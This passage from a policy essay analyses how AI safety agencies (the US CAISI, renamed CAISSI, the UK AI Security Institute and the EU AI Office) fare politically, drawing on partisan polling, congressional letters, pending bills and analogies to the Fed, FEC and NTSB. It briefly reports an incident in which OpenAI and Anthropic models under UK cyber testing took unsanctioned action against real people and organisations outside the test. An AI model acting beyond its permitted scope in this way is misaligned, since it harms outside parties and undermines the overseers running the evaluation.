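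This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the testers may have had more influence than they could show. If the account is broadly right, no AI agency issued a ruling in the June dispute, so the dispute provides almost no evidence about whether the public would accept one.

One argument for making agencies answer to elected leaders is that, as Chief Justice Roberts wrote, presidential control lets people know whom to blame. Here the president's own appointees, whom he could dismiss at any time, controlled every step, and members of Congress still could not tell who had decided. When five Democratic senators complained in August, they addressed their letter to six officials and asked which of them was responsible for what. Presidential control may make accountability possible, but it doesn't help much when the order, the evidence and the names are all secret.

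### Objections from both parties

In a US Senate letter (2026), the senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but complained that nobody could predict what it would do next. They argued that companies might delay models and that customers abroad might switch to Chinese ones that seemed less likely to suddenly become unavailable. They asked for public standards, a chance for companies to answer the evidence against them, and a way to appeal. In the longer term, they wanted Congress to put the process into law.

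Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on June 26 about the halt to publication. He praised CAISI's staff as a trusted resource for American companies and pointed out that their public reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA should have a large role in testing, and he did not mention the order against Anthropic.

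In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why CAISI kept losing its leaders and why the administration had blocked its reports. He also complained, as many Republicans might, that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Trump's own AI plan had told the centre to study this.

Think tanks did not split cleanly along party lines. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Two months later, the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion, describing the framework as voluntary in name only. The free-market James Madison Institute warned that any administration able to approve models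 before release could extract concessions from the companies, including restrictions on speech. The administration completed the framework in early August without publishing it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

But agreement among experts can hide a partisan split among politicians. The senators who objected to the handling of Anthropic were all Democrats. Budd, the Republican, defended the centre's right to publish, which is a much easier request to make of a president from one's own party. The critics also disagreed about remedies, since some wanted a licensing system with proper rules and others wanted no licensing system at all.

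Hardly any of these critics blamed CAISI. Budd and Khanna both wanted it to do more in public, and OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it a week before the halt to publication became known. Carpenter describes a similar early reputation at the FDA, which was respected by the professionals who dealt with it. Such respect might bring the centre defenders in a crisis, but it is not diffuse support among voters, most of whom have probably never heard of the centre. It has also required little sacrifice from the centre's admirers so far, because CAISI has never blocked a release.

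### The centre since July

Fall resigned on July 20, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department said it had always meant the appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

By then CAISI had been given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's order in September that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. A future president may well want to restore the old term, which would mean renaming the centre again.

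The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

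In November, two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or hide findings to please the AI industry. Others thought the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Both could be right. In June the decision-makers were in the White House and the testers were mostly elsewhere, so moving the testers closer might give their results more weight. But it would also give voters who distrust the president more reason to distrust those results. The arrangement's informality makes this worse, because under a formal one Congress and the public would at least know who is in charge. If the centre clears a model next year from a company friendly to the White House, its staff will find it hard to prove that nobody pressured them.

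### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won power the following July, kept the institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Liz Kendall, Labour's technology secretary, was still promoting its work in April 2026. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she told journalists many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it had shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses.

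Each of the two institutes began under one party and passed to the other, and each lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025. Neither can order a company to do anything. They differ mainly in funding and openness.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a temporary loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
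| Reports on American models | None listed since June 2026 | Still publishes them |
| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Where it sits | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |

The British funding figure is an estimate from two comparisons that are consistent with each other. ABC News counts only the American centre's yearly $10 million and puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer also counts the loan and says the British institute has almost six times as much.

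The British institute also seems to have more influence. Transformer notes that OpenAI, in its published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in its document for Fable and Mythos, credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI's critics worry about this kind of close link to the head of government, but it has caused less alarm in Britain, perhaps because the institute still publishes its findings and the prime minister has not used them against a company.

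In August 2026 the UK AISI had to report a failure in its own cyber tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute published an incident report and changed its procedures. This openness was much like Ruckelshaus's "fishbowl" at the EPA, and it may have helped the institute's reputation with experts. But in the Dutch experiment on food safety, a bad record hurt an agency more than a good one helped it, so the public might remember the incident but not the institute's openness about it.

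Support from two governing parties is a good start, though neither has had to give up much to provide it. The institute's findings mostly concern American companies, which have few defenders among British voters, and it has never taken a product away from anyone. It also has no legal protection, so a future government could close or silence it as easily as the Trump administration silenced CAISI. Conservative and Labour backing would not bind Reform UK, the Liberal Democrats or the Greens if one of them shared power. Party leaders would probably have to take a clearer position on the institute if it ever told ministers to block a model that millions of British people used.

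### A binding ruling, which nobody has tested

No AI agency is known to have stopped a model on its own authority and then faced the political reaction. The American and British institutes lack that authority. The European Union's AI Office comes closest. It opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used them to make a binding decision on any model yet, so there is no public reaction to study.

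Even an EU ruling would only partly fill the gap. The AI Office does the technical work, but the Commission makes the legal decision, and its members are politicians chosen by national governments and approved by the European Parliament. The EU also has no two-party system, so people who disliked a ruling might blame a foreign bureaucracy before they blamed a rival party.

The nearest precedent comes from an older kind of regulator, Italy's independent data protection authority. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister and leader of the right-wing League, publicly called the order disproportionate. The authority did not give way to him, but it set out what OpenAI had to change, and ChatGPT returned about four weeks later. The episode put much less strain on the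 regulator than a permanent ban on a dangerous model would, because the issue was privacy, the product was only four months old, and users got it back quickly.

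## Would an AI ruling divide the public by party?

There is no binding ruling to study yet, so the best evidence on how Americans would react to one comes from polls and a few experiments. Democrats and Republicans agree about AI more than about most issues, and large majorities of both want the government to control it. But they gave those answers before any agency had blocked a model. Both parties also trusted the CDC in April 2020, before their views of it diverged.

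Voters who want strict rules should mostly accept a strict ruling if people judge an institution by its decisions, as Bartels and Johnston think. But if people judge it by who controls it, their agreement about the rules may matter little once a party leader objects to how an agency has used them.

### Support for rules in both parties

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, within a week of the order that took Anthropic's newest models offline. According to its report, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans would let the federal government stop a company from releasing any AI system "found to pose a risk". The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the survey shows no clear difference between the parties.

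In other 2026 polls, majorities in both parties were also worried about AI or wanted more control over it. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reports a poll from just before the order, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the weeks after it. Three more polls date from September and October: *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page release with no named pollster or sponsor; Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, reported in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

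| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | The government should be able to block a risky system | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety is the top priority, not innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Navigator Research, October | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
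| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Annenberg, June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The gap between the parties is smallest when pollsters ask about a danger and largest when they ask about the government. Hardly anyone in either party wants a risky model on sale. But people who say the government has done "too little" are partly judging those who run it, who were Republicans at the time of the polls. The polls also differ in other ways, including how they define a Republican, so this pattern is only suggestive.

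Some organisations that poll on AI want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation. In *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, so a pollster can shift the result by almost 20 points by changing the wording. The Institute for Family Studies opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes its survey, which found that about 80% of voters want Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Navigator advises progressive groups on their messages, and Verasight sells surveys to companies.

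However, the broad finding does not depend on these groups. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by Quinnipiac University, which has no obvious stake in the answer, reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed this.

People can easily favour safety when a poll asks about nothing else. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) instead reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. The experiment was run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each hypothetical plan for regulating AI put either innovation or safety first, gave control to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose plans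 that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. Americans preferred safety and government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Left-right ideology did not affect these choices, and neither ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation at all. That is encouraging, but the analysis of ideology combined all seven countries, and being on the right in Brazil or India is not the same as being a Republican. Also, none of the plans carried a politician's name or took a product away from anyone. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found a contrary result in Germany, where support for legal requirements in a 2023 national survey depended strongly on political alignment.

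### Backing a rule without trusting the regulator

Voters can want the government to regulate AI and still distrust the people who would do it. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). As with the health agencies, the party that lost the White House lost more trust than the other party gained. Most people probably had little experience of federal AI regulation in either year, so the change of president is the most likely cause, though some Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's policy of deregulation.

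Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in 2025, but they differed in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. In a survey that March, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to do so.

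*Trump and AI* found that the same group of voters divided by party much more over Trump's handling of AI policy than over whether safety should come first. The gap between the parties was 7 points on safety and 36 points on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of. Another 42% of Republicans were unsure.

Verasight's 83% is puzzling because most Democrats had little confidence in the federal government to regulate AI well, yet most were willing to let it block models. They may have been thinking of government in general rather than Trump's. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since it assumed that somebody had already found a real risk. In a disputed ruling, the two sides would disagree about whether the risk was real. Even if the losing side accepted that dangerous models should be blocked, it would argue that this one was safe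 and that the agency was biased or incompetent.

People also judge a power separately from the body that holds it. When Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, and 21% chose AI companies. A federal agency does better when people judge it on its own. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support for one in both parties. In a Harris survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, 2026). Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, a president could probably fire such an agency's members from the other party.

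### What people made of the Anthropic order

Verasight also asked about the order itself in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). To determine whether Anthropic's model was safe, 30% of adults trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, and Democrats preferred it by a smaller margin.

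Verasight then asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes. Similar shares of each party again gave the same answer, with 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans choosing the government. Among all adults, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. The question about blocking risky systems had no "not sure" option, which probably inflated the large majority in favor. Many supporters of that power may never have thought about it.

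The parties' agreement in June could therefore reflect low attention more than a settled view. Politicians had not given voters much guidance either. On the first day of the survey, according to Duncan (2026), House members from both parties wrote to the administration asking why it had imposed the restrictions. A Republican who saw that news had no reason to think loyal Republicans supported the order.

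The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same questions before and after the order. It interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both rounds.

| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| All adults | 65% | 68% |

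The summer wave had a margin of error of 3.5 points for the whole sample. For its 515 Republicans the margin would be between 5 and 6 points, so their apparent change could easily be chance. The overall rise was 2.5 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so there may have been no change. The order did not measurably widen or narrow the gap between the parties on this question. The spring wave is an imperfect baseline because it overlapped with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

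The survey was sensitive enough to detect a large change on another subject. Opposition to building data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so both parties moved in the same direction on a concrete local issue. The Anthropic order was much more remote from most people's lives. The share of adults who had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI was 43% in the summer, no higher than the 45% in the spring.

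### Adding a politician's name

The earlier dispute, over military use of Anthropic's models, shows how quickly opinion can divide. On February 25, after the Pentagon had threatened the company but before it imposed a penalty, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) asked 1,976 adults first about general principles and then about the dispute. Morning Consult ran the survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. About two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters whether they sided with Anthropic or with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The table shows the share who took the company's side on each question.

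| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict use of their technology | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Opposed to using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 57% | 29% | 28 |
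| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Hegseth's name is only one possible reason for the jump in the last row. By March the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and more people may have heard about the dispute. Change Research also asked people to choose between two sides, which tends to bring out party loyalty. Still, in Morning Consult's February survey, 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so low attention did not keep the views of the two parties' supporters close for long.

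In June, when Verasight's question mentioned only "the U.S. government", more Democrats trusted the government than trusted Anthropic. The subject had changed from weapons and surveillance to the safety of a model, so the two polls are not directly comparable. But they make it unlikely that Democrats had a fixed opinion about whether the government or the company should prevail.

Only a survey experiment can isolate the effect of a proposer's name, and Verasight included a small one in its June poll. It asked people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A randomly chosen half of the sample, 841 people, read that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who sits with the Democrats. The other 849 read the same text, but with the proposal attributed to "a Senator".

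Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it. Among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%, which accounts for most of the overall drop. Verasight's report does not give the number of Republicans in each half of the sample. If they made up about a third, the margin of error on their 11-point drop would be roughly 10 points, so the true effect could be from almost nothing to about 20 points.

Sanders's name is a fairly weak party cue because it came without any argument or attack, and nearly half of Republicans still supported a plan much more radical than safety testing. If Republican support for the power to block risky systems fell by the same 11 points, 69% would still be in favour. An attack by the Republicans' own leader on a particular ruling could do more damage, but nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment on AI regulation. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political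 Polarization*, registered an experiment for autumn 2026, but it varies whether people think about their economic or cultural identity, not which politician is speaking.

Unlike Verasight, the Institute for Family Studies showed voters statements by public figures without saying who had made them. 44% agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that called AI a threat to "the working man". Some Democrats who agreed with it might have changed their answer if they had known it was his.

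### Which voters a ruling would anger

The reaction would probably also depend on which company lost. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of companies' reputations, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year (Axios, 2026). In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was only 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the reputations of Nvidia, Meta and X had also improved among Republicans relative to Democrats. Republicans would therefore have more reason to suspect bias if a Democratic president's agency ruled against OpenAI.

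Anthropic's gap in the 2026 ranking was just 1 point, which is surprising after the partisan split in March. Many Republicans may have backed Hegseth in the dispute without coming to dislike the company. Others may have known little about it, since only 51% of adults in Verasight's June poll had heard of its Claude models.

Politicians who wanted to attack a ruling could easily argue that it helped China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

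This argument may be less effective when the danger is specific. In Verasight's poll, 48% of adults were very concerned that AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 25% who were very concerned about falling behind China. Republicans also support some security measures more often than Democrats do. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, which ended the day before the Anthropic order, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. An agency that blocked a model because it could help build a weapon might keep more Republican support than one that cited the general risks of AI.

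AI has become a more prominent issue since the June order. In Navigator's polls, the share of people who put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Majorities in both parties still wanted more regulation in October, though their agreement should have started to break down by then if it existed only because few people were paying attention.

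But the politics around the issue had changed. In early June, YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) found that 17% of Americans thought Democrats would handle AI better and 17% thought Republicans would. The rest saw no difference or were not sure. By late September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage. Republican leaders may respond by moving closer to the Democrats' position or by attacking it. If they attack it, they would probably find it easier to turn their voters against the agency than against regulation itself, because most of those voters will still want strict rules.

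## Which arrangements protect an agency when one party turns against it?

If a party's leaders attack an AI agency while their voters still want strict rules, those voters can protect it only if they notice the attack and care about it more than about prices or immigration. Research on legitimacy often assumes that politicians leave a trusted institution alone because they would lose support by attacking it. But when voters don't notice or don't care enough, the agency has to rely on the law, on powerful allies, and on a design that limits what its opponents can do to it.

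### The 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court

In November 1936 Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and his party, the Democrats, won more than three quarters of the seats in Congress. The Supreme Court had struck down several of his main economic laws, and in February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for every one over 70 who did not retire, up to six. The plan had failed by July, and people often cite its defeat as proof that public loyalty protects the Court.

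Public opinion helped, but less than that suggests. Gallup's polls showed the country almost evenly split, with opponents of the plan usually slightly ahead. A 1987 study of these polls by Gregory Caldeira, Gibson's longtime co-author, found that support for the plan fell as the justices upheld Roosevelt's new labour law in April 1937 and one of the most conservative of them announced his retirement in May. Historians still disagree about whether the plan caused the Court's shift, since the justices had privately voted on a key minimum wage case before Roosevelt announced the plan. Either way, the Court had stopped blocking his programme, so enlarging the Court seemed less urgent.

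Many in Roosevelt's own party also turned against the plan. Burton Wheeler, a Democratic senator, led the opposition, while Republicans kept quiet and let the Democrats fight each other. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes gave Wheeler a letter rebutting Roosevelt's claim that the Court had fallen behind on its work. In July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. The public was evenly split, which made it safer for Democratic senators to defy a popular president but can't explain such a lopsided vote.

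An AI agency could also survive by giving in to the hostile party, for instance by approving a model it would otherwise have blocked. That might save its budget and staff, but the public would lose the protection the agency is funded to provide.

### Attacks that voters don't notice

Roosevelt's plan was in the news for months, but a president can weaken an agency much more quietly by leaving it without a permanent head. Miller and Piper (2024), in *Acting(s) without Consequence*, expected the public to object when temporary "acting" officials fill posts that normally require Senate approval. They ran three survey experiments about Joe Biden's first two years as president. One concerned his progress in filling government jobs, and the others concerned controversial decisions and failures at the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both had acting heads at the time. Some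 participants read that the heads were only temporary, and why this could make an agency work less well.

People thought less of an agency when they learned that it had an acting head, but only after a conspicuous failure. The results were much the same whichever party people supported. Biden's ratings hardly suffered, so when the public blamed anyone for the vacancy, it blamed the agency rather than the president.

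Participants read only a short text, and a long campaign by the other party might have provoked a stronger reaction. But CAISI's lack of a permanent director is even less visible than a vacancy at the FDA, and these experiments give little reason to think that voters would punish Trump for it.

### Who defended the Federal Reserve

Investors reacted faster than voters when Trump turned on the Fed in 2025. On April 21, after he called Jerome Powell "a major loser" and demanded lower interest rates, American shares, government bonds and the dollar all fell. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In July, reports that he was about to fire Powell pushed up long-term borrowing costs, and Trump denied the reports within hours. Nobody can be sure what changed his mind, because trade policy was also unsettling investors that spring. But he wanted lower borrowing costs, so he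 had an obvious reason to avoid raising them.

A few politicians helped as well. In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department was investigating him. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. Republicans had a majority of only two on the committee, so losing his vote would leave the committee tied. Tillis was not running for re-election, which made it easier for him to defy Trump. The courts also kept Lisa Cook in office while she fought her dismissal.

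These defenders were better placed to stop a public dismissal than private pressure. Cain (2026), in *By Loyalty and Leverage*, looked for signs that presidents had influenced Fed officials since the 1950s. The evidence suggested that they did so through direct meetings and, more tentatively, that they did not do so through Congress or public opinion. Richard Nixon, for example, repeatedly met and phoned Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair, about interest rates and Nixon's chances of re-election. One of Nixon's advisers was glad to have discussed Fed board appointments with Burns, so that Burns "sees that he doesn't have complete control".

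Long terms also protect officials less than their length suggests. Fed governors have 14-year terms but stayed for seven years on average. Of the 93 departures Cain counted, 64 were resignations and only 9 came at the end of a term. An AI agency could make private pressure harder by publishing a log of its leaders' contacts with the White House and companies, much as Ruckelshaus published officials' calendars at the EPA.

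An AI regulator could not count on investors to defend it, because many of them own shares in the companies it would restrain. If a president fired an official for delaying a company's model, that company's shares would probably rise. Insurers, banks and power companies might defend the regulator because a dangerous model could do them a lot of damage, but that harm would still be hypothetical. Rival AI companies might also defend it, but their support would make it look captured by the industry.

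An AI safety agency would have some supporters in Congress. Seven of the 26 House members who founded an AI safety caucus in November were Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). In September, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

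None of them has yet had to defend an AI agency against a company their own party likes. In his June letter, Senator Ted Budd defended the centre's work largely as a way to stay ahead of China. That argument gives a Republican little reason to support delaying an American model.

The courts would help least. They could order a president to obey a statute, but Congress has not yet passed one establishing CAISSI.

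### Equal seats for both parties

Congress could give each party a veto over an agency's decisions, in the hope that the agency would then not need defenders. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty, so neither party alone can use it against the other. But when the commissioners split three to three, the complaint fails, which favors the accused.

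According to a 2017 report by Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who was leaving in frustration, the FEC deadlocked on about 3% of its substantive votes in enforcement cases in 2006 and about 30% in 2016. Republican commissioners have replied that many deadlocks reflect honest disagreement about what the law forbids. The FEC has also gone for long periods without the four members it needs to act, including most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020, which included a presidential election.

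Both parties have left the Federal Election Commission in place for half a century, perhaps because it seldom hurts either of them. An AI commission split evenly between the parties in the same way would probably last too. But it would tie on the cases that divided the parties, where its judgment would matter most.

### Investigating without regulating

The National Transportation Safety Board avoids many fights because it has less power than a regulator. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes, but only a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Within a day Trump suggested that diversity hiring was to blame. The board investigated for a year and faulted the FAA, mainly for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's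 approach path.

Because the NTSB does not write the rules, it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. However, the FAA must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. The design also did not stop Trump from dismissing the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in May 2025.

AI testers would have a harder job than crash investigators. After a crash, people agree that something went wrong and want to know why. A tester who warns about an unreleased model is predicting an accident, and the company can say that the accident would never have happened.

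### Agencies that both parties like

Republicans and Democrats view some federal agencies almost equally favourably. In August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 75% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats had a favourable view of the National Weather Service. For the National Park Service, the figures were 78% and 79%.

Legal independence can't explain the popularity of the Weather Service and the Park Service. The Weather Service is part of the Commerce Department, like CAISI, and the Park Service is part of the Interior Department. A more obvious reason is that both agencies give people something useful and stop hardly anyone from doing what they want. If so, an AI regulator can't become as popular by copying their structure.

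But light burdens on the public are only part of the explanation. The Census Bureau asks most people for little more than a completed form, yet Democrats like it much more than Republicans do. Its counts determine how many House seats each state gets, so the parties have a lot at stake in its work. An AI agency might place no burden on most voters and still divide them if its decisions seemed to help one party's donors or allies.

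The Weather Service also has the advantage that anyone can check its forecasts. In 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the service's Birmingham office publicly contradicted him. The service's parent agency then issued a statement supporting Trump, but the storm missed Alabama, and everyone could see that the Birmingham office had been right. An AI testing body could build a similar record by publishing predictions that people can check later, such as how soon hackers will find a way round a model's safeguards.

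Popularity gave the Weather Service a little protection. It lost several hundred employees in early 2025 as the administration cut the federal workforce. After loud complaints, the administration allowed it that summer to hire up to 450 people. CAISI has no comparable group of users across the country who would notice if its work got worse.

### Putting the centre into law

Members of both parties want to establish the centre in law. MeriTalk reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill to do this in February 2026, and that a Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024. The U.S. House science committee voted unanimously for another bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

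Transformer points out that a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. The House bill, as drafted two days before its introduction, would also require the White House to include the centre's director whenever it brings agencies together to discuss AI policy. The director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. That might have given the testers more say in what happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

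But the bill would not have prevented the order to stop publishing. It leaves publication of test results to the director, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, so a secretary who wanted results withheld could choose a director who agreed. The bill also gives the centre no power to regulate. Information that companies share with the centre would stay secret unless they agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it could also leave the testers with strong evidence of a danger that no regulator was allowed to use.

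The bill would provide $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. The section establishing the centre would also expire after five years, so opponents could then end the centre by blocking its renewal, without having to win a vote to abolish it.

### Private auditors and fixed thresholds

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also proposed a more ambitious U.S. House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have given the centre $100 million a year for three years and the job of licensing private auditors for the largest AI developers. It would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption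 of state laws* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft was left with almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats found the override of state laws too broad.

In July 2026, Obernolte introduced a separate U.S. House bill on the most advanced models, the *FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would fix in advance which companies it covers. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. An under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and any change would take at least 180 days to apply. An official therefore could not lower the thresholds to cover a company the president disliked, but might still exempt a favored company by raising them.

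The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it lets developers set their own thresholds for judging that risk. Auditors then assess whether developers have reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Honest auditors could disagree about that, and so could political parties.

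The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would report to the company and the government simultaneously at least every six months. Large developers would need a separate yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules, and would have to publish a summary within 30 days and explain any redactions. Because this duty falls on companies, a White House could not stop publication just by giving an order to an agency, as it did with CAISI.

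Auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they judge also pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The bill would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent.

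The US attorney general could sue companies that broke the bill's transparency rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could also sue, even if the US attorney general chose not to. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold, and a US attorney general who favored the company could file one to delay the state. Most state attorneys general are elected as Democrats or Republicans, so a company could easily call their lawsuits political.

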